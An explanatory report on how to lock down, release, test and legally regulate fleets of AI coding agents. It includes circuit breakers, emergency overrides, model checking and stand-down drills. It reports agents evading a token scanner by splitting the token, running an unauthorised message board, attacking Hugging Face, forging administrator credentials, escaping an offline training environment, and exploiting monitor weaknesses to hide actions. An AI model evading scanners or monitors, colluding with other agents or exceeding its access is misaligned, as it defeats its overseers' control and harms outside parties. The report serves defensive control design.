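| 10:01 | 4.7% | autonomous | lockdown |
| 10:02 | 5.3% | lockdown | lockdown |
| 10:03 | 1.8% | autonomous | lockdown |
| 10:04 | 5.2% | lockdown | lockdown |
| 10:05 | 1.6% | autonomous | lockdown |
| 10:06 | 1.5% | autonomous | lockdown |
| 10:07 | 1.2% | autonomous | autonomous |

With a single limit, the agents change mode six times in five minutes, and each lockdown interrupts work and cancels approvals. The other rule releases them once. Its stricter threshold keeps them locked at 10:01, and its waiting period keeps them locked at 10:03, when one good reading comes between two bad ones. Hysteresis is the engineering term for a gap between the limits for entering and leaving a state. Most thermostats use it to keep the heating from switching on and off every few seconds.

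This works because the website's failure rate is still informative while the agents are locked. Many other triggers stop firing as soon as lockdown begins. Suppose an agent has read a planted instruction and copies 30 customer records a minute, and a monitor locks it down after any minute with more than 20. The locked agent copies nothing, so the count drops to zero, below any threshold. If the lockdown resets after a minute, the agent copies for half of the first hour, taking 900 records. A 30-minute waiting period reduces that to 60 but doesn't remove the cause.

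Automatic reset is therefore reasonable when the trigger measures the cause, such as a checker that goes down and then recovers. If the trigger was the agent's own behaviour or a stolen credential, the lockdown should stay in place. OpenAI's Control Room has both kinds of block. The Insider reports that the block during an outage lifts when the service recovers. That recovery is no reason to cancel an order to stop a particular job. A company can lift one restriction and keep the other if it stores them separately.

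### The circuit breaker

Software engineers have a standard pattern for automatic reset, which Michael Nygard popularised in his 2007 book *Release It!*. A circuit breaker is a piece of code between a program and a service that the program calls. It has three states:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after, say, five failures in a row, the breaker refuses every call immediately. The program doesn't waste time waiting, and the service gets a chance to recover.
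- Half-open: after, say, 30 seconds, the breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

The breaker states "open" and "closed" are named after electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed. An open breaker therefore refuses calls, which is confusing alongside "fail closed", where "closed" means refusing. If the breaker in front of a policy service is open and the harness refuses deployments, the harness is failing closed.

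The pattern works well for a policy service that crashes now and then, but several of its assumptions don't hold for an agent. Applied to an agent, it would mean locking the agent down after five bad actions and then allowing one trial action every 30 seconds.

A breaker treats the trial call as a fair sample of the calls that will follow. A service that answers one call will probably answer the next, but an agent may choose a harmless action on the trial and a harmful one afterwards. OpenAI ran into this problem while testing new safeguards on a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) cautions that when researchers replay a situation in which the model misbehaved, the model won't necessarily try the same thing again. If an agent takes a harmful action in a fraction $q$ of trials, the chance that $n$ independent trials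 all look clean is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 10%, a single trial looks clean 90% of the time, and it takes 29 trials for the chance that all of them look clean to fall below 5%. If $q$ is 1%, it takes about 300 trials.

Unlike a broken service, an agent may also look for ways around the breaker. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying. When a scanner blocked an attempt for containing an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces to get past the scanner. A trial every 30 seconds gives such an agent 120 attempts an hour. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting around the restriction, the chance that at least one succeeds within the hour is about 70%.

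Finally, the pattern assumes that a failed trial is harmless and easy to recognise. That is true of a call to a dead service, which returns an error, but an agent's trial action might delete a table without the database returning an error.

### Releasing the agents in order

Suppose the company has locked down all 200 coding agents because of a stolen credential. Before releasing them, it has to find the cause, or it may fix only the symptom.

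In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after fixing only part of a security problem, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 4 July, heavy activity by agents in training and testing knocked out an internal service that they used to install software. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known hole, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and had rebuilt a message board that they were using, without permission, to share information. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. A team at OpenAI had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know that the board existed.

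Next, the company uses the record of what each agent started to check that every in-flight action has settled. If the status of any action is unknown, the lockdown stays in place. A program that has lost its access to the model may still be running, as CIOL points out about Control Room, so restoring access too early could let it carry on where it left off.

Then the company cancels the old approvals and clears the queue. Raising the mode number has already made the approvals useless, but somebody still has to decide which of the held requests the company wants. The agents should start new sessions, because a planted instruction may remain in an old conversation or in notes an agent saved for itself. Investigators should copy this material before anyone deletes it. OpenAI's rebuild of its software service also wiped the message board.

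The company issues new credentials after this cleanup, because a thief who still has a way in would steal them too. It also has to replace any compromised key that signs credentials. On 13 July, five days after OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, agents obtained the software service's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials.

The agents leave lockdown only then, and they go to safe mode first. There, an agent has to ask before it can do something harmful, such as deleting a database, so a person can refuse. This works only if the person reads the requests. The 93% acceptance rate for Claude Code's prompts suggests that many reviewers would soon stop reading them, so safe mode needs fresh reviewers and a limited number of requests.

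The company can then widen the agents' authority in steps:

| Step | What runs without approval | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 agents in safe mode | Reading | 300 requests reviewed, with no sign of the original problem |
| Ten agents with more authority | Reading and editing | 300 edits reviewed, with the same result |
| All agents with that authority | Reading and editing | Head of security approves the return to autonomous mode |
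| Autonomous mode | Reading, editing and deploying | |

Counting actions is better than counting days, because a week without problems proves little if the agents hardly did anything. The 300 actions calculated above would probably reveal a problem that affects at least 1% of actions, but not an attacker who waits until the agents can deploy again. If the problem returns at any step, anyone allowed to tighten the mode can send the agents back to lockdown.

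### How OpenAI resumed its paused research

After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused the use of its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure path for running code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. Some workloads restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to the new environments.

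For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still on hold, as was its largest planned training run. OpenAI was using smaller runs first to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. This order resembles the release procedure above, starting with a narrow path and leaving the run with the most at stake until last.

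The more careful restart didn't prevent the September incident, in which a run failed to stop automatically. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement on what followed. OpenAI had already replaced live internet access during training with an "offline world" of saved web pages. On 20 September a model got out of it through a misconfigured network service, and OpenAI paused frontier training. When training resumed on 1 October, after a pause of at most 11 days, OpenAI kept the offline restriction but changed its method of enforcement.

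Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, covers escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI had left a few connections open for services such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the software and tightened the network limits.

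Testing the repair by attacking it gives much stronger evidence than a trial period without incidents. But OpenAI claims only that its agents found no internet route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, so the claim depends heavily on how good the monitors are. On 22 October the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. An outside check before 1 October would have made the case for restarting more convincing.

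OpenAI has also begun to write down its conditions for continuing. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the documents may fall well short of what an aviation regulator would accept. OpenAI now includes attacks by its own agents in the evidence for these cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

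Training still had no live internet access in November. OpenAI says this will remain so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't explained what those safeguards would look like. Without a stated condition, OpenAI could relax the restriction under pressure to train faster, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved enough.

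### Emergency override

Sometimes the company can't wait for the whole procedure. An attacker may be exploiting a security flaw in the website, which the company normally patches through its coding agents, or a gate may be blocking its own repair, as the Kubernetes webhook did. An emergency override is a temporary exception that lets a named person do one urgent task while the lockdown stays in force for everything else. Hospitals have a similar arrangement, often called "break the glass", which lets a doctor open a patient's record without the usual permission and explain why afterwards.

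A few named people should hold the override, on different shifts so that one of them is always reachable. No agent or monitor should hold it. Where possible, the holder should do the work from their own account and not through an agent.

The override should end automatically, either when the named action is finished or after a short time, such as 30 minutes. Extending it requires a new decision. Any key issued under the override has to expire with it.

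Even in an emergency, the override shouldn't let its holder delete logs, switch off monitoring, change who may loosen a mode or extend the override itself. It also shouldn't permit the kind of action that caused the lockdown. For example, if the agents were locked down for copying customer records, an override for patching the website shouldn't include access to those records, because the patch doesn't require it.

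Since the override skips the usual gates, the log is the main way to find out later whether someone misused the override. The log should be on a system that the override's holder can't edit, and each use should alert the other holders at once. If the main log is down, the service can write to a backup, but it should refuse the override if both writes fail. Someone can then still make the repair by hand, using the key that the company keeps away from its agents. Frequent overrides usually mean that the lockdown rules are too broad, and the company should fix them before people start treating the override as routine.

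### Requiring two people

A company can require two people to approve a release, so that one mistaken, dishonest or hacked employee can't end a lockdown alone. The NIST catalogue calls this dual authorization. The drawback is that two people are harder to reach than one. Suppose each approver is reachable at night 90% of the time, and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over each one's account:

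| Who can release the agents | Chance that enough people are reachable | Chance that an attacker can release them |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 90% | 2% |
| Any one of four | 99.99% | 7.8% |
| Two named people | 81% | 0.04% |
| Any two of four | 99.6% | 0.23% |

Requiring approval from any two of four people is better on both counts than requiring it from one named person. The figures are invented and assume that the approvers are independent. If all four log in through the same system, an attacker who controls that system can impersonate any two of them. The second approval also adds no protection if the second person approves whatever the first one sends. The second approver should look at the evidence separately, and the person who asks for the release shouldn't count as one of the two.

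One person is enough to lift a small lockdown. When the monitor on OpenAI's long-running model pauses a session, the user can examine the session and continue it if the alarm was false. This avoids a queue of requests for a second opinion, but the user wants the task finished and may be too quick to call an alarm false. Lifting a lockdown of all 200 agents should require two approvers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

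NIST advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response. Ordering a lockdown should not require a second person. The company could let one holder start an emergency override alone, with the override ending after ten minutes unless a second holder confirms it.

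## How are these modes tested, and what must a developer be able to show?

Many faults in operating modes stay hidden until an emergency, so a developer has to trigger them beforehand. For example, if the timer that ends a ten-minute emergency override runs in a program that has crashed, the override stays open, and nobody notices in normal use because the work still gets done.

### Properties precise enough to test

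"The agent is safe in lockdown" can't fail a test, because it doesn't specify which event would disprove it. The company with 200 coding agents could test these properties instead:

1. After a lockdown takes effect, the harness dispatches no action outside $W(\text{lockdown})$ until an authorised release.
2. A lockdown takes effect within $D$ seconds of the order, even if the policy service, the log or the network is down.
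3. No unknown result leads to a looser mode.
4. The harness dispatches no action unless every gate that applies to it has passed.
5. A restart never gives an agent more authority than it had before.
6. No approval from before a lockdown permits a dispatch after the release.
7. A sub-agent never has a permission that its parent lacks.

The first property is worth little without the second, because a developer could satisfy it by declaring a lockdown "in effect" only once the last action had gone out. Let $t_0$ be the time when the control service receives the order and $t_r$ the time of the release. If the harness dispatches an action outside $W(\text{lockdown})$ at time $d$, the two properties together require

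$$d \le t_0 + D \quad \text{or} \quad d \ge t_r$$

A harness that never dispatches anything has all seven properties, so a developer could fix every failed test by making the harness refuse more actions. The list therefore also needs properties that require useful work, for example that a permitted action runs within a minute once its gates have passed, and that an authorised release gets the agent out of lockdown.

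### Twenty-seven cases

The table covers all 27 combinations of three modes, three gate results and three stages of an action for the coding agent's deployment. The gate result is the most recent one, and a queued action has whatever approval it needed when it entered the queue.

| Mode | Gate result | Proposed | Approved, in the queue | Dispatched, no reply yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Pass | Approve and dispatch | Dispatch | Wait for the reply |
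| Autonomous | Fail | Refuse | Cancel the approval | Cancel if that is safe, and alert a person |
| Autonomous | Unknown | Refuse for now, and check again | Hold, and check again | Look up the outcome; don't resend |
| Safe | Pass | Ask a person | Dispatch only if a person approved it | Wait for the reply |
| Safe | Fail | Refuse | Cancel the approval | Cancel if that is safe, and alert a person |
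| Safe | Unknown | Refuse for now, and check again | Hold, and check again | Look up the outcome; don't resend |
| Lockdown | Pass | Refuse | Cancel the approval | Follow the plan for in-flight actions |
| Lockdown | Fail | Refuse | Cancel the approval | Follow the plan, and treat the action as suspect |
| Lockdown | Unknown | Refuse | Cancel the approval | Follow the plan, and record the outcome as unsettled |

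It is easy to mishandle an approved deployment in safe mode. The deployment may have entered the queue in autonomous mode, where the gate's approval was enough, before someone switched the system to safe mode. The gate still passes and the queue entry is still marked "approved", so a harness that checks only those two things dispatches the deployment even though no person has looked at it. The harness can avoid this only if each entry records who or what approved it.

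In lockdown, the harness must cancel a queued deployment even when nothing is wrong with it. Testers who try only bad deployments will miss a failure to do this, because the gate would block those in any mode. A lockdown test should therefore use actions that every other check would allow.

The hardest case is the last one in the table. The deployment server hasn't replied and the policy service is down, so the company doesn't know whether customers have the new version or whether the deployment was still permitted when the request was sent. It is too late to refuse the request, but if the server can stop a deployment and restore the old version, the harness instructs it to do so. Otherwise the deployment finishes, and a person decides whether to reverse it. In both cases the harness sends no second deployment request, and the agent stays in lockdown until a lookup with the request key establishes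 the outcome.

Each of these 27 cases involves only one action, and none covers a mode change that arrives while the action is moving between stages. When several things can happen at once, there are too many cases to write out by hand.

### Trying every order of events

In model checking, engineers write a simplified description of the system's states and the steps between them. A program then explores every state the system can reach and tests the properties in each. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there.

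Suppose the harness handles a deployment in three steps: it reads the mode, gets a pass from the gate, and dispatches. A lockdown takes three steps too: the command arrives, the harness changes the mode, and the harness confirms that the lockdown is in effect. The steps of the two processes can interleave in 20 sequences. In seven of them, the harness reads "autonomous" before the change and dispatches after the confirmation, which violates the first property. A tester who lets one process finish before starting the other will try only two of the 20 sequences, and neither causes a violation. If the harness reads the mode and dispatches in a single step that nothing can interrupt, no sequence causes a violation.

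Model checking is particularly good at finding faults that appear only after a long and unlikely chain of events. Newcombe and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, describe a fault in Amazon's DynamoDB database that could lose data and took at least 35 steps to trigger. A model checker found it after design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it.

The number of states grows quickly, though. A model might have three modes at the control service, three at the tool (which may not have received the latest change), three gate results, and a stop order that is either in transit or not, which makes 54 combinations. Adding one action that can be in any of five stages gives at most 270 states, which a computer can check almost instantly, but ten such actions give up to 527 million. Engineers therefore keep the model small and assume, reasonably but without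 proof, that most faults will show up with two or three actions.

A clean result from the checker applies only to the design, and programmers can still make mistakes when they turn it into code. The checker also won't find faults in anything the engineers left out of their model. If the model doesn't include restarts, for example, the checker won't detect that the harness always restarts in autonomous mode.

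### Random sequences

Random testing runs the real harness. A program generates long sequences of events, such as mode orders, tool requests, crashes and late replies, and checks the properties after each event. Testing tools usually shorten a failing sequence automatically by removing events as long as the failure still occurs. A failure after 140 events might be reduced to four, which a programmer can trace more easily: lock the agent, crash the harness, restart it, request a deployment.

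Most of these tests don't need the model, because the limits should hold whatever it requests. A short script can stand in for it and request every tool call on the list, including calls that a real model would make once a year. The script can also produce 100,000 events with little compute. If there are ten equally likely kinds of event, a particular run of four should turn up about ten times.

A smaller number of tests should still use real models, because these models find routes that no tester thought of. For example, OpenAI's long-running model disguised an access token by splitting it in two, which a script would have tried only if someone had already thought of it.

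### Breaking the checker, the log and the network

Normal use exercises a gate's pass and fail results but rarely its unknown ones. Testers have to cause those deliberately:

| What fails | How to cause it | What should happen | A fault this can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Kill it, delay its reply or make it return nonsense | The harness holds the deployment and ignores a late "allow" | A timeout counts as a pass |
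| Log | Fill the disk | Lockdown still works, and release doesn't | The harness treats both directions alike |
| Network | Block messages in one direction only | The agent loses its authority when its current permission expires | The agent's status reports get out, so it looks healthy, but stop orders can't get in |
| Clock | Set it back an hour | Expired keys stay invalid | An old key works again |
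| Harness | Crash it halfway through a mode change | It restarts with only what both modes allow | It restarts in the mode from its configuration file |

Testers should also combine faults. The Kubernetes outage described earlier needed both an unresponsive webhook and an upgrade, and a test of either one alone might have passed.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason, for example because the agent never tried to deploy. The tester can rule this out by removing the gate and confirming that the test then fails.

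Developers can also test against past incidents. In October 2026, three US agencies published a guide to incidents with highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guide recommends checking before a restart that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's trajectory. A model may not repeat its behaviour in a replay, so it is more reliable to send the recorded tool calls to the new gates and then have real models look for variations.

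### A stop order against a dispatch

Random timing is a slow way to test the race between a stop order and a dispatch. If the harness takes two milliseconds between reading the mode and dispatching, and the stop order arrives at a random moment in a one-second run, the order will land in that gap about once in 500 runs. A tester would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of hitting it. The tester can hit it much faster by pausing the harness in the gap, sending the stop order, and then letting the harness continue.

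The evidence should come from the tool, because the agent framework's own report in Khan's tests did not show the actions that took effect after a cancellation.

### Testing again after an upgrade

These results apply only to the versions tested. A new model may use tools in unexpected ways, and an updated tool may have an option that no rule covers. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested upgrades to the skills of a simulated robot arm, with six rounds of upgrades and 15 random starting points. When every new version was installed directly, the share of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. When each version first had to pass a series of checks, there were no unsafe activations, but the robot completed 67.4% of its tasks, compared with 72.9% under direct installation.

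The checks included a sandbox trial and a shadow deployment, in which a new version runs alongside the old one without taking control. Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the upgrade faults that the sandbox alone missed. A company could test a stricter gate the same way, by having it evaluate real requests for a week without enforcing its decisions. Rolling back to the previous version worked in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation, so rollback is a poor substitute for testing first. The study covered upgrades to a simulated robot rather than mode changes, so its percentages don't carry over to office agents.

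### Measuring the stop time

To measure the revocation delay, the company needs a start and an end that the agent can't influence. The delay runs from when the control service receives the order to the last action that any tool accepts. A tester can simply have a test agent make a harmless call to every tool ten times a second, so the last accepted call gives the delay to within a tenth of a second. If the tool and the control service run on different machines, the tester has to compare their clocks first, because a two-second difference would make the result wrong by two seconds.

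The tester must send the order at random moments, because always sending it just before a cached authorisation expires will produce almost no measured delay. The developer should report the longest delay observed next to the limit the design is supposed to guarantee, such as the 35 seconds OpenAI states for Control Room.

An agent is easiest to stop when little is happening, so the measurements should also cover heavy load, a partial network failure, a model partway through a long answer, and a tool still working on a request. Zhan and colleagues' containment system did much worse under heavy load, so a figure reported without its test conditions is almost useless.

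### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the company stops an agent 300 times and it works every time. By the same calculation as for trial actions after a lockdown, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, provided that the trials are independent and only for the conditions it tested. In general, the limit $p$ after $n$ clean trials is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

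| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the developer fixes the fault, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested different software.

If each of 200 agents fails to stop 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one keeps going is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. To claim a 95% chance that all 200 stop, the company would need about 11,700 single-agent trials without a failure, or 59 trials in which it successfully stops all 200 together. Both options require almost the same number of individual stops, but the second doesn't assume that agents fail independently. They often don't, because they share a gateway, a network and a control service.

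Trials within a set are also hard to make independent. Three hundred runs of one script on one machine may be closer to one trial than to 300, because a fault that depends on the input will appear in every run or in none. In the robot study, the six upgrades in each run built on one another, so it is safer to count the 15 starting points. Fifteen clean runs are consistent with an unsafe activation in as many as 18% of such runs.

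The calculation also doesn't apply when an opponent chooses the conditions, because the opponent can look for ones in which the stop fails. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. No number of trials with cooperative agents can settle that. Testers can get somewhat closer to an answer by instructing an agent to resist the stop and giving it the time and tools to try.

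### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests the whole organisation's ability to stop its agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines it as a check that an agent told to stand down can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that organisations, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, shouldn't give agents any access until they are sure they can stop them in this way.

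The two halves of the definition need separate checks, because an idle agent may still hold a working key, and a script may still be running after the agent that started it has lost its keys. To check the first half, the company has to try every credential the agents had and confirm that each system refuses it. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, lists what an organisation should catalogue for this: execution roles, API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and the chains of trust between services. Delegation tokens are easy to forget, because an agent may have passed one to another program.

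For the second half, the company watches the tools for new effects. It has to watch for longer than the longest schedule or queue it knows about, because an hour without new effects doesn't rule out a job set for midnight.

The drill has to include agents working together. According to a METR investigation cited by Homeland Security News Wire, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Stopping one of those agents would have proved little, because the others could have continued its work.

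For its 200 coding agents, the company could run the drill like this:

1. It gives the agents a shared project in a copy of its systems, with sub-agents, scheduled jobs and work that passes from one agent to another. Each task carries a unique label.
2. At a time that the on-call staff don't know in advance, it orders half of the agents into lockdown.
3. It tries the stopped agents' credentials and searches the tools' logs for their labels.
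4. It checks whether the other 100 agents have picked up the stopped agents' tasks.
5. It locks down the rest, repeats the checks, and then takes the agents through the release procedure.

Tests of single agents can't replace the fourth step. If a locked-down agent leaves a deployment half-finished on a shared task list, an unlocked agent may finish it. The lockdown has then failed, even though neither agent has broken its own limits.

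A drill on part of the system can also mislead. Participants in a NIST workshop said that isolating one host may not stop further unauthorised activity, because agents can use many tools and connected services (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). Matthew Rogers of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives a similar warning about isolating critical infrastructure. He says short, isolated tests can make a system look as if it works, and operators don't know whether it does until they have tested all of it (MeriTalk, *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*).

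Testing everything at once is dangerous because a failed drill leaves agents running. The copy used for the drill must therefore have no route to real systems, and someone has to verify that. TechRadar describes evaluations in which a misconfiguration left Anthropic's supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic's models reached live systems after being told they were in a simulation. A drill could go wrong in the same way, particularly if its agents are instructed to resist.

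The company should also count what it stopped unnecessarily. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation may suspend far too much if it can't tell how far an incident extends. If a drill aimed at 10 agents stops 60, the staff will hesitate to give the order in a real emergency.

### What the developer should have on file

An outside reviewer should be able to repeat the tests from the developer's records. The records must therefore include the permissions in each mode, the properties and versions tested, and the conditions and results of every trial, including the failed ones. The most useful record may be the list of faults that the tests found and how the developer fixed them. If that list is empty, either the system is exceptionally good or the tests are weak, and the record of deliberately removed gates helps a reviewer tell which.

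The reviewer should also choose some of the tests, because even a developer acting in good faith may test only the failures it had in mind when it designed the system.

### What laws, bills and official guidance require

No text in the table explicitly requires an agent's controls to fail closed:

| Text | Status | Working stop | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Law; these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required for high-risk systems | Not required; Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans |
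| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Would be required of the largest developers | No such clause |
| US Senate bill | Announced in September 2026 | An "emergency button" | Not covered in IT Brew's account |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guide | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommends shutdown policies for failed controls and monitors |
| UK amendment | Rejected | Proposed a "kill switch" | Not covered in TechRadar's account |

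Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". That wording fits machines that can't simply be switched off. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this. It doesn't define "fail-safe", which is ambiguous. A developer could therefore claim that a system complies even though it keeps working when its checker fails, if continuing makes it resilient.

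The EU has postponed both duties. Obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall under neither category. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55 to manage risks and report serious incidents. TechRadar notes that Article 55 doesn't mention a red button.

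In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill would require developers to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, made by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The company with 200 agents wouldn't be covered, though its model vendor might be.

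Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to act after certain serious incidents. The developer would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical data. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill doesn't require stop drills before an emergency or set a maximum stop time.

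The bill's one fail-closed rule applies to officials. A developer can ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request counts as refused.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes red-teaming and other structured testing. That could be a serious gap, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the emergency power might not apply if the same thing happened again. IT Brew notes that the bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in that attack. It also mentions the Senate bill, but only for its proposed "emergency button".

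The guide that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published on 16 October 2026 was written for agents in training and evaluation, and it comes closest to asking for controls that fail closed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should have shutdown policies for when controls fail, or when monitors stop working or have been tampered with. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) A policy could leave the decision to a person, so this is weaker than requiring the software to stop by itself. For agents already involved in an incident, the guide recommends automatic shutdown, along with pausing similar agents.

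The guide also recommends drills, outside auditors and tests of the monitors. Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The guide is voluntary, but according to the National Law Review article, it is likely to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

The guide's definition of a "control incident" excludes cases where an agent follows a planted instruction, because the guide treats the attacker's text as an instruction. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects to this exclusion. It also criticises the guide's list of what to monitor for leaving out the identities and API tokens that a deployed agent acts through. A company that used only that list to plan a stand-down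 drill could miss a token that still works.

In the UK, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. TechRadar reports that the government rejected it, arguing that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking access to models at home wouldn't prevent people from building or misusing them elsewhere. These are reasonable objections to a national switch for all AI, but they don't justify letting a company run agents that it can't stop.
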